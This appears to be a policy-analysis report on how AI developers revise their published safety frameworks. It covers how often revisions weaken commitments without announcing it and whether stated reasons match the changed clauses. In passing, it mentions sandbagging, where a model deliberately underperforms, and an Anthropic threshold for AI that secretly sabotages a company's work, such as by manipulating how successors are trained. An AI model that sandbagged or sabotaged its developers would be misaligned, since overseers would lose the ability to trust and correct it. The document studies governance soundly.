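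Redlines show changes much more completely than written summaries do. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five material changes. Someone who read only Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision would have missed or only partly understood two of the five. But a redline marks trivial and important edits the same way, and readers have to work out whether an edit makes the policy stricter.

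The 75% figure needs two qualifications before it can be read as evidence of pressure. First, Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. There were 54 such changes, and leaving them out lowers the share to 70%. Second, the figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only about 48% of all material changes. So developers usually loosened the old commitments that they changed, but whether their frameworks became weaker overall depends on how much the new commitments are worth.

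The gap in silence between weakenings and strengthenings also depends on how silence is defined. Under the lenient definition, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent. The gap is wider under the stricter definition because of partly announced changes, which make up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Developers mention the general subject of a change about as often for both, but they more often omit its direction when they have loosened a rule. Zhu finds this pattern consistent with decoupling but draws no conclusion about intent, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new measures.

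Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the one under the strict definition would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). But the test assumes that all changes are independent, and those within one revision aren't, because the same people usually write them up at the same time. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which is more reassuring, though half of the revisions contained four or fewer strengthenings.

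### How far to trust the coding

An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude, a language model, first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. Next, the model coded all 710 three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments where any of these runs differed from the existing code, had fresh copies of the model code them again blind, and settled the remaining differences.

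Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the answer and decided every disputed case, so all these checks could have missed a bias in Zhu's reading. Agreement among the models also can't rule out a mistake they share.

As a further check, two other Claude models each coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

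alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The two models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material (alphas of 0.94 and 1.00), but much less about whether the developer had announced a change (0.59 and 0.60). Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all of the disagreement about announcements was over whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

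The strict rate depends on that distinction, but it was fairly stable. On the sample, it was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. When Zhu revised the codes for the full set, it fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% over the same revisions, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. These corrections are a reason to put less weight on the 30% than on the 64%, but they made the developers look better, so they don't suggest that Zhu was steering towards a dramatic result.

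The results also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a developer makes two material changes and announces only one, so the strict rate is 50%. If the coder splits the unannounced change into three smaller commitments, the rate rises to 75%, although the documents are the same. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation using whole sections of the frameworks, and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Comparisons between developers are fair only if the coder divides all their frameworks in the same way.

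There is also nothing to compare the 64% with. Banks or drug companies might be just as silent when they revise their published policies, or much less so. The closest parallel is Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), a preliminary study of policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in late 2025. It classifies announcements by how much notice the platform gave, which channel it used and whether users could refuse the change. The platforms often gave advance notice of significant changes, but YouTube, for example, removed colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances without any. Because the study uses selected examples, it can't show what share of all changes the platforms left unannounced. Applying Zhu's procedure to the same policies could provide that figure.

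### Explaining a change and listing every change

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power when xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions of theirs. Both companies lost points on several criteria. For example, xAI had committed in February 2025 to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August had changed this to "may notify". DeepMind had named three internal councils with a role in governance, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

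Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that the developers may have learned that their original commitments were badly calibrated, or may even have strengthened their internal practice while simplifying the public document. Without a changelog and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or weakening it. A missing explanation is therefore only modest evidence of pressure.

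In a later update, Stelling and colleagues contrasted these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company released with extensive public reasoning about removing its unilateral pause commitments. They took this as proof that developers can revise their frameworks more openly. But Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, of which Anthropic partly announced 31 and did not mention 27.

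Both assessments are fair. Anthropic explained its most important change at length but did not list all the others, and it published no redline for this revision, although it has published one for every revision since. An outsider can examine the reasons Anthropic gave, but those reasons can't explain changes it never mentioned. If the stated reasons would not lead anyone to expect the unmentioned changes, those changes may be the more revealing part of the revision.

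The law doesn't yet close this gap. Zhu points out that a general description can satisfy California's duty to justify material changes. It can also satisfy the European Union's code of practice, which calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it has reduced silence.

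### Monitors that log edits

Outsiders may first hear of an unannounced change from a group that monitors company policies. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the project also tracks apparent violations. Comparing versions of a policy would not reveal these, because a company can break a rule without changing it.

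Watchtower is more useful for finding changes than for estimating how common they are. It has no published coding rules or measure of reliability, and the people who run it have a firm view of the subject. Gallagher argues that commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model, and that companies should not write their own standards. Readers should check each logged edit against the two texts, as they would with the company's own changelog.

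Other monitors compare copies of web pages and report any difference. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and said the framework now led with an article on cybersecurity. The only difference was in the list of suggested articles under "Keep reading" on the framework's web page, and the framework itself was unchanged. ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity, but a researcher who only counted its alerts would have wrongly recorded a revision to the framework.

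Monitors can add the date of a change. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* keeps past versions of policies from 59 AI platforms, including safety frameworks. Open Terms Archive checked 141 documents from 48 generative AI services twice a day from September 2023 until December 2025. Checks that frequent let an outsider date an unannounced edit to within about half a day and see whether it came just before a product launch or just after a rival's release.

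## Checking the stated reason against the changed clauses

An outsider with a full list of changes can check whether the developer's explanation accounts for them. If the developer acted for the reason it gave, that reason should justify most of the clauses it changed. The developer should also have made any other obvious changes that the reason calls for.

### How to run the test

1. Split the stated rationale into separate claims. "Our thresholds were unclear and our rivals ignored them" contains one claim about measurement and another about competition.
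2. For each claim, write down which clauses it would justify changing, and in which direction. Do this before studying the actual changes closely, since it is easy to stretch a claim afterwards.
3. Compare the two lists. Mark each changed clause that no claim justifies, and each claim that led to no change.
4. Collect the reasons the developer gave at other times and to other audiences, such as reporters and investors. Note which claims appear everywhere and which appear only once.

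The change log at the back of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, includes an earlier revision whose stated reason matches the changed clause well. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in version 2.0, it said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This reason concerns one clause and supports a longer interval. An outsider could also check it later by seeing whether the tests became more thorough.

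Even an exact match between the stated reason and the changed clauses doesn't show that a company learned something, because whoever writes the explanation already knows which clauses changed and can choose a reason that fits. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic widened the group of insiders whom its ASL-3 security does not have to stop. It reasoned that the danger from chemical and biological weapons came mostly from large numbers of users getting past a model's defences, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This reason fits the changed clause exactly, but Anthropic made the change in May 2025, the month it first switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, when it would otherwise have had to start meeting the stricter requirement.

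The comparison therefore works like one of Collier's hoop tests, although failing it shows only that the stated reason can't be the whole explanation.

### The reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it first said that the old policy had pushed the company to build better classifiers, that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. It then described three problems.

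The first was ambiguity. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

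The second problem was that governments had acted slowly and policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more capable models, a point for which Anthropic cited RAND's report on security.

Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the company would show its evidence to governments and rivals, who would then help with the safeguards that were too hard for one developer. Instead, its evidence was weak, the government was unreceptive, and the company would have to implement the hardest safeguards alone. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

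In the policy itself, Anthropic adds a fourth reason, which it calls a collective action problem and presents as the one that drove the new approach. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

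The third and fourth reasons are easy to confuse because both concern what a company can do "unilaterally". The third is that the company can't build the safeguard alone, and whether that is true is mostly an engineering question. The fourth is that the company could build the safeguard or stop work, but doing so alone would achieve little or even make things worse. The fourth reason depends on a forecast of what rivals will do, and for a company that sells AI models, it also supports the more profitable course.

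### Which reasons justify which changes

GovAI compared the old and new policies soon after the revision. The table compares the main changes GovAI found, and one thing Anthropic kept, with the four reasons.

| Clause | Best available reason | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment dropped | Rivals would carry on | Well, although the old policy already made some allowance for rivals |
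| RAND Security Level 4 moved to the industry recommendations | One company can't achieve it alone | Partly, since the evidence concerns Level 5 |
| Two thresholds for AI research merged into one | Ambiguous thresholds | Poorly |
| Radiological and nuclear risks removed | None | Not at all |
| ASL-3 safeguards kept | They proved feasible at reasonable cost | Well |

Of the four reasons, only the one about rivals can justify dropping the pause commitment. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is at least as good a reason for caution as for dropping the commitment, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Being unable to build a safeguard isn't enough either, because a company that promised to stop until the safeguard exists would still have to stop. To reject that conclusion, the company needs a further argument that stopping would do harm, and the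 claim about rivals provides one.

A footnote in the old policy already partly dealt with this problem by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same thresholds without equivalent protections. So Anthropic did not strictly need to delete the promise to avoid falling behind. GovAI still prefers the deletion because relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.

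Anthropic never uses the word "pause" in its announcement. It describes the change as separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, although Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said the biggest change was the move away from pausing. A reader could follow the whole argument about ambiguity, politics and difficulty without realising that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

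The stated reason fits the security clause less well than it first appears to. RAND judged Level 5, its highest security level, "currently not possible", but Anthropic moved Level 4, which is also meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic quoted RAND only to illustrate how hard the later requirements might become, and it gave no comparable evidence about Level 4. An estimate of Level 4's cost and timeline would show whether the company had found the standard unworkable or merely expensive. The claim about rivals gives Anthropic a second argument for the change, since an attacker who can steal a similar model from a less secure company gains little from attacking Anthropic. But that argument would apply even if Level 4 were quite achievable.

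The stated reason fits the changes to the AI research thresholds less well. Version 2.2 had two thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, defined as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic also dropped its promise, tied to the lower threshold, to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

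If ambiguity was the problem, Anthropic should have replaced a threshold that was hard to judge with an easier one. The rate of progress has not been easy to judge. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that the leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, used the report's figures to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

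Anthropic could not have known all this in February, so the later trouble doesn't show that its reason was insincere. However, it wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add thresholds that were earlier or easier to measure, even though it had just removed an earlier one.

Anthropic used the threshold for biological weapons as its example of ambiguity, but that threshold barely changed. Anthropic instead changed what it asks of developers who reach the threshold. It used to specify lists of controls, which it came to find too rigid, and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. The new recommendation is a reasonable way to handle the ambiguity but doesn't reduce it.

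None of the stated reasons addresses the removal of radiological and nuclear risks. GovAI guesses that Anthropic had come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would make the change a case of learning. OpenAI had moved the same risks out of its main categories ten months earlier, which gives this guess some support but could also mean that Anthropic imitated OpenAI. There is less sign of pressure, because nothing suggests that covering these risks had delayed a release or greatly burdened Anthropic.

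Anthropic also removed its references to cyber operations, again without explanation. OpenAI placed a model at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity later that year, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic had learned this danger was small. But the old policy had only listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, so removing the references weakened the policy less than removing a formal threshold would have.

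Some of the unexplained changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could secretly sabotage the work of an AI company, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained. It does not discuss this threshold in the announcement either. It also split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel kinds, and now requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. Anthropic does explain two other new measures at length, the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

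Anthropic left some stricter changes unexplained as well as looser ones, so its silence about nuclear risks is weak evidence of any motive. A company that rewrites a whole document will usually fail to explain some of the smaller edits. The gap in the argument about Level 4 is stronger evidence, because Anthropic discussed the difficulty of security directly and would probably have said so if it had studied Level 4 and found it unachievable.

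### What Anthropic told other audiences

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME magazine the simpler reason that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats the remark, along with a board member's comment that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

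Kaplan's remark agrees with the policy, where Anthropic names the collective action problem. In the announcement, however, Anthropic discusses safeguards that one company can't achieve alone, but not the danger that rivals would overtake a company that paused. Readers would therefore think mainly about uncertain science and unhelpful governments if they read only the announcement, and about competition if they read only the interview.

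The difference between the interview and the announcement could have innocent explanations. An interviewer chooses which remarks to print, and "competitors are blazing ahead" is more quotable than a paragraph about laboratory trials. Kaplan could also hold this view for safety reasons, because a careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others build AI. Even so, only the reason Anthropic left out of its announcement can justify its most important change, so an outsider trying to explain that change should give the interview more weight than the announcement.

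Investors are a useful third audience. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. A company has to warn investors about anything that might seriously harm the business, and misleading them can be expensive.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes several of Anthropic's warnings to investors. Anthropic said that the regulation it supports could limit how it develops and releases products, or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". It also said that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wants other limits on the pace of AI to apply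 across the industry. Mowshowitz also finds a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

These passages confirm that Anthropic regards restraint as a disadvantage when others don't share it. They are weak evidence about the February revision, because the company wrote them eight months later and almost any company with strong competitors would include similar warnings. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic also plays down in the filing how much it would give up for safety. If so, the filing probably understates the company's concern for safety. Anthropic may also understate its concern for sales when it addresses the public. Concern about rivals appears in the policy, the interview and the filing, which makes it more credible than a reason given only to an audience that would welcome it.

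Ambiguity also holds up in this comparison. Zinner traces Anthropic's revisions to one paragraph of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. A company selling shares gains little from admitting that it can't easily measure its own progress, so the difficulty is probably real. However, it explains few of the changes in version 3.0.

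Anthropic's later behaviour complicates its argument about pausing. In February, Anthropic had argued that a developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The two positions are compatible if the February argument applied only to stopping development, because a company that holds back releases gives up sales but can continue its research and keep up with its rivals technically.

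The November decision is some evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment purely to protect its revenue, because a company that cared only about revenue probably wouldn't hold back its best products. But Anthropic may have had new commercial or political reasons for restraint by then. It can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which the old commitment did not allow.

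### Persuasion at OpenAI and a lost figure at DeepMind

In the Beta Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. It promised not to release a model that still scored above "medium" in any tracked category after safeguards were applied. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI explained that it now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not merely a continuation of an existing danger), and either instantaneous or irremediable. It did not say in the announcement which of these five criteria persuasion fails. The last is the most likely, because an influence campaign usually takes time to work and others can respond to it. Persuasion may also fail the "net new" criterion, because people have used propaganda for centuries.

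The criteria can justify dropping persuasion as a tracked category, but not removing it from the framework. OpenAI created a second group, Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. It put nuclear and radiological risks there, along with long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Persuasion could have gone into this group too. To justify leaving it out, OpenAI would have had to argue that persuasion, unlike these, could never cause severe harm of the relevant kind, and it did not argue this in the announcement.

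OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may suit the problem better than a test before release, since investigators can see what real campaigns do. But none of them stops OpenAI from releasing a highly persuasive model, which the old rule could have done.

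The timing suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. OpenAI had rated two of its 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1, "medium" for persuasion, and a rating one level higher could have blocked a release. That gave the company a commercial reason to remove the category. But its staff had also gained experience testing for persuasion, and they might have concluded that the tests were not very useful.

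Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is a smaller case. The company said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical capability levels, its name for thresholds, to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. The revision removed the "2x" figure and the 2020–2024 baseline from one of those definitions, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

If "sharpened" means easier to apply, removing the number and the dates does the opposite. Two honest evaluators are more likely to disagree about a "substantial" acceleration than about a doubling. But the new requirement that someone has actually used the model to accelerate research is arguably sharper, because evaluators can observe what has happened more easily than they can predict what a model might do.

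The announcement therefore justifies one half of the edit but is hard to reconcile with the other, the removal of the 2x figure. Anthropic's difficulties with a similar threshold suggest that DeepMind might have found the figure impossible to measure, which would have been a good reason to remove it. But the reason DeepMind gave was sharpening, and removing a figure because it can't be measured is almost the opposite of that.

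### What the law requires developers to explain

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their justification within 30 days.

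The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so a paragraph like DeepMind's about sharpened definitions could plausibly satisfy it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A false justification could in principle violate this rule, but a true one that omits the main reason would be much harder to challenge.

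A developer with a separate compliance document, as Anthropic has, may be able to loosen its better-known voluntary policy without having to justify the change under California law, as long as the compliance document stays the same.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires more detail. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must keep a changelog of how and why their safety framework changed, with a version number and date. They must give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see less, because the code only requires developers to publish a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

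A regulator could use the "why" to ask for the reason behind each listed change, which is close to what the rationale test needs.

Anthropic promised to log the differences between versions of its policy, but it has done so unevenly. The entry for version 2.0 runs to about a page and a half, with separate explanations for most of the changes. The entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Outsiders therefore have less information about the reason for a particular clause in version 3.0 than for clauses in the smaller revisions before it.

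### How a court inferred a false reason

Courts sometimes have to decide whether an official's stated reason was a pretext, meaning a reason given to hide the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court did this by comparing the stated reason with the record of how the decision was made.

In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Several states, cities and advocacy groups sued, fearing that the question would discourage immigrant households from responding.

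The documents showed events in a different order. Ross had wanted the question since taking office and had told staff to make it happen. Staff looked for another agency to request it, and tried the Department of Homeland Security and the immigration courts' administrators before anyone settled on voting rights as the reason. Ross then contacted the attorney general personally. Commerce officials helped with the Justice Department's request, and the department declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

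Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, concluded that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He wrote that judges did not have to show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court sent the decision back to the department, which soon dropped the question.

The mismatch alone would not have been enough. In another part of the ruling, a different majority of five held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. Roberts also accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and that political considerations may influence them. But the stated reason appeared to have played no real part in the decision. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.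 He warned that judges who look for pretext will find evidence of it in many ordinary decisions.

Thomas's warning applies to anyone who studies safety frameworks. A reader who expects a company to be dishonest can find a clause that doesn't match the stated reason in almost any long revision. The challengers in the census case obtained emails and testimony from inside the government through their lawsuit. Outsiders studying an AI developer rarely have such evidence, so they can see that a reason fits the changes badly but can't tell whether someone invented it after the decision was made.

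The Court found only that Ross's official reason did not explain the decision, and it did not establish his real one. Similarly, the poor fit between "sharpened" and the removal of the 2x figure doesn't show that competition caused DeepMind's edit. The staff who made the edit may have had a good technical reason that the colleagues who wrote the announcement didn't know. A developer may also withhold a reason because it would reveal a security weakness, or because its lawyers advised against publishing it.

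Unlike Ross's explanation, Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 gives reasons that plainly bear on the largest changes. The policy includes the competitive reason, although the announcement leaves it out. The mismatches suggest that the explanation is incomplete rather than invented. They also give reason to ask the company what Security Level 4 would have cost, and why it removed the earlier research threshold while suggesting that another might be sensible.

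## Comparing developers that faced the same conditions

One company's policy can't show what the company would have written without rivals, political pressure or new laws. Other developers provide a rough comparison, because they sell similar models in the same market and many of the same laws apply to them. If several developers loosen the same clause within a few months, the changes probably have a common cause. A developer that changes a clause alone, after an experience only it had, is more likely to have learned something from that experience.

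A shared cause need not be pressure. Several developers can also learn the same lesson at about the same time, or copy one another.

### The comparison as a subtraction

Economists call the formal version of this comparison difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group affected by some event and subtract the change in an unaffected group.

Suppose Larkfield and its six rivals each had 20 firm security commitments, and only Larkfield ran mock attacks. Over the next year Larkfield loosened 8 of its commitments, while its rivals loosened 6 on average:

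effect of the mock attacks = (−8) − (−6) = −2

The mock attacks would then explain about two of Larkfield's eight changes. Whatever loosened the rivals' policies would explain the other six.

This comparison works only if Larkfield would have changed as much as its rivals without the mock attacks. Researchers usually test that assumption by checking whether the groups were changing at similar rates beforehand. Few AI developers have a long enough record for this test. Of the twelve whose frameworks Zhu collected, five have published one version, four have published two, and only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have published more.

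Seven developers are also too few to rule out luck. Even if the mock attacks had no effect, there would be a one-in-seven (14%) chance that Larkfield loosened its policy more than any rival, which is the clearest ranking this comparison could produce.

Two problems would remain even with more data. Competition affects every developer, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Developers also read one another's frameworks. If Larkfield's rivals loosened their policies because Larkfield had, the subtraction would count their changes as the result of a shared cause, when they resulted from Larkfield's experience.

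Anthropic's testing interval shows how hard it is to find a lesson that only one company learned. When Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024, it cited its own experience. A commenter on the critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds that Anthropic had just finished a round of tests three days late. These details suggest that the lesson was specific to Anthropic, but Google DeepMind made a similar change four months later. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), DeepMind had aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and it replaced that figure with "regularly". DeepMind may have run into the same difficulty, copied Anthropic, or wanted more freedom.

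### How far each developer loosened its policy

Across all developers, about three quarters of the changes to old commitments weakened them, but this share varied widely between developers. The table gives Zhu's counts for each revision. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document. The table leaves out an xAI revision with only one material change.

| Revision | Date of new version | Weakened, out of old commitments changed | Share | Weakened, as a share of all old commitments | New commitments |
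|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 of 32 | 94% | 73% | 10 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 of 60 | 93% | 81% | 26 |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 of 57 | 82% | 64% | 22 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 of 15 | 73% | 65% | 9 |
| DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 of 24 | 71% | 52% | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | June 2026 | 24 of 34 | 71% | 50% | 10 |
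| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | February 2026 | 9 of 13 | 69% | 23% | 8 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | August 2025 | 17 of 27 | 63% | 40% | 7 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 of 24 | 46% | 22% | 57 |
| DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 of 16 | 38% | 15% | 11 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | December 2025 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 2% | 5 |

Adding up each developer's revisions gives a weakening share of 94% for OpenAI, 88% for Anthropic, 73% for the South Korean company Naver, 69% for Microsoft, 65% for xAI, 58% for DeepMind and 46% for Meta. (Zhu's tables disagree by one about the total for DeepMind's version 3.0, which makes almost no difference.)

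Six of the seven developers loosened more old commitments than they tightened, so some shared cause seems likely. One possible cause is that first versions promise too much, because nobody knows which promises are unworkable until someone has tried to keep them. For five of the developers, one of these rows covers the first revision of their framework.

Chance probably doesn't explain the differences. If every change were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 80% to 98% for OpenAI and from 28% to 65% for Meta. Changes within a revision aren't independent, so the true ranges are wider, but a 48-point gap is large.

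Microsoft weakened most of the commitments it changed but left two thirds of its framework unchanged, so it helps to have both percentages in its row. Anthropic, by contrast, weakened four fifths of all the commitments it had made in version 2.2.

These percentages don't measure how much each commitment matters. Only 11 of Meta's 81 material changes weakened anything, since it added 57 commitments. But one of those 11 weakened its rule against releasing high-risk models, a rule that probably mattered more than many of the additions.

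DeepMind's share fell from 71% to 38% in less than seven months. Competition between developers did not obviously ease in that time, so steady competitive pressure can't be the whole explanation. DeepMind may already have removed its most burdensome rules in September, or it may have learned that its initial thresholds were too high. In version 3.1 it added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not yet severe. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but the new section on governance thin.

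According to the same analysis, this was the only version of DeepMind's policy without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a short section to its announcement from the previous September. A company that tightened its policy mainly for publicity would probably have publicized the change more.

### Starting points, dates and laws

A developer with a strict framework has more to loosen than one that has made few firm promises, however much pressure they face. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, the median developer got 18%. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would have got 54%.

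Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks in 2023, when there was little to copy. Seven other developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025. By then they could see which of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises looked burdensome or awkward, and leave them out. The table would not show such omissions, whether they came from learning or from an unwillingness to accept the burden, because a company can't weaken a promise it never made. Part of the gap between OpenAI and Meta may therefore come from differences in their first frameworks.

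The revisions also cover different lengths of time. OpenAI's covers 16 months, Naver's two years, and DeepMind's latest less than seven months. A company that revises late faces different rivals and has seen how others revised their policies, so it is a poor stand-in for a company that no one had influenced.

The European Union published its code of practice in July 2025, and California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI issued a new version of its policy two days before the California deadline. Zhu finds a weakening share of 78% for revisions before the deadline and 72% for those after it. This small fall may have nothing to do with the law, since mostly different developers revised their policies in each period.

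Laws can also lead developers to loosen voluntary policies. Microsoft said it moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews to align the schedule with "regulatory obligations". The EU code specifies an assessment at least every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have relaxed its own rule to the legal minimum. Someone comparing only the dates and directions of policy changes could easily mistake this for an effect of competition.

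Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had published no second version by September 2026. Anyone who argues that competition forces every developer to loosen its policy has to explain why these five did not. Some of them do not compete to build the most capable models, and others may have made few promises that restricted them. A company may also leave an old document unchanged because nobody there is maintaining it. Amazon is the most informative of the five because it is large and sells its own models, but one unchanged policy is weak evidence.

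### How clauses about rivals developed

Comparing one type of clause avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't require adding up dissimilar changes. The best candidates are competitor clauses, which let a developer relax or tighten its safeguards according to what rivals do. They bear directly on competitive pressure, and three leading developers have them.

Anthropic wrote the earliest such clause into version 1.0 of its policy in September 2023. Anthropic could envisage a "substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in a "situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help to stop it. It would loosen them only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

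In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little risk. It dropped the requirement to consult governments and promised instead to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

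*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the idea behind the footnote but points out that it blurs two arguments. A developer that stays behind the leaders can say that its models add little to the danger. One that wants to win the race because it thinks its rivals would do worse should be willing to add a lot of risk if that prevents a greater one. The footnote depended on Anthropic's added risk being small, so only the first kind of developer could honestly rely on it.

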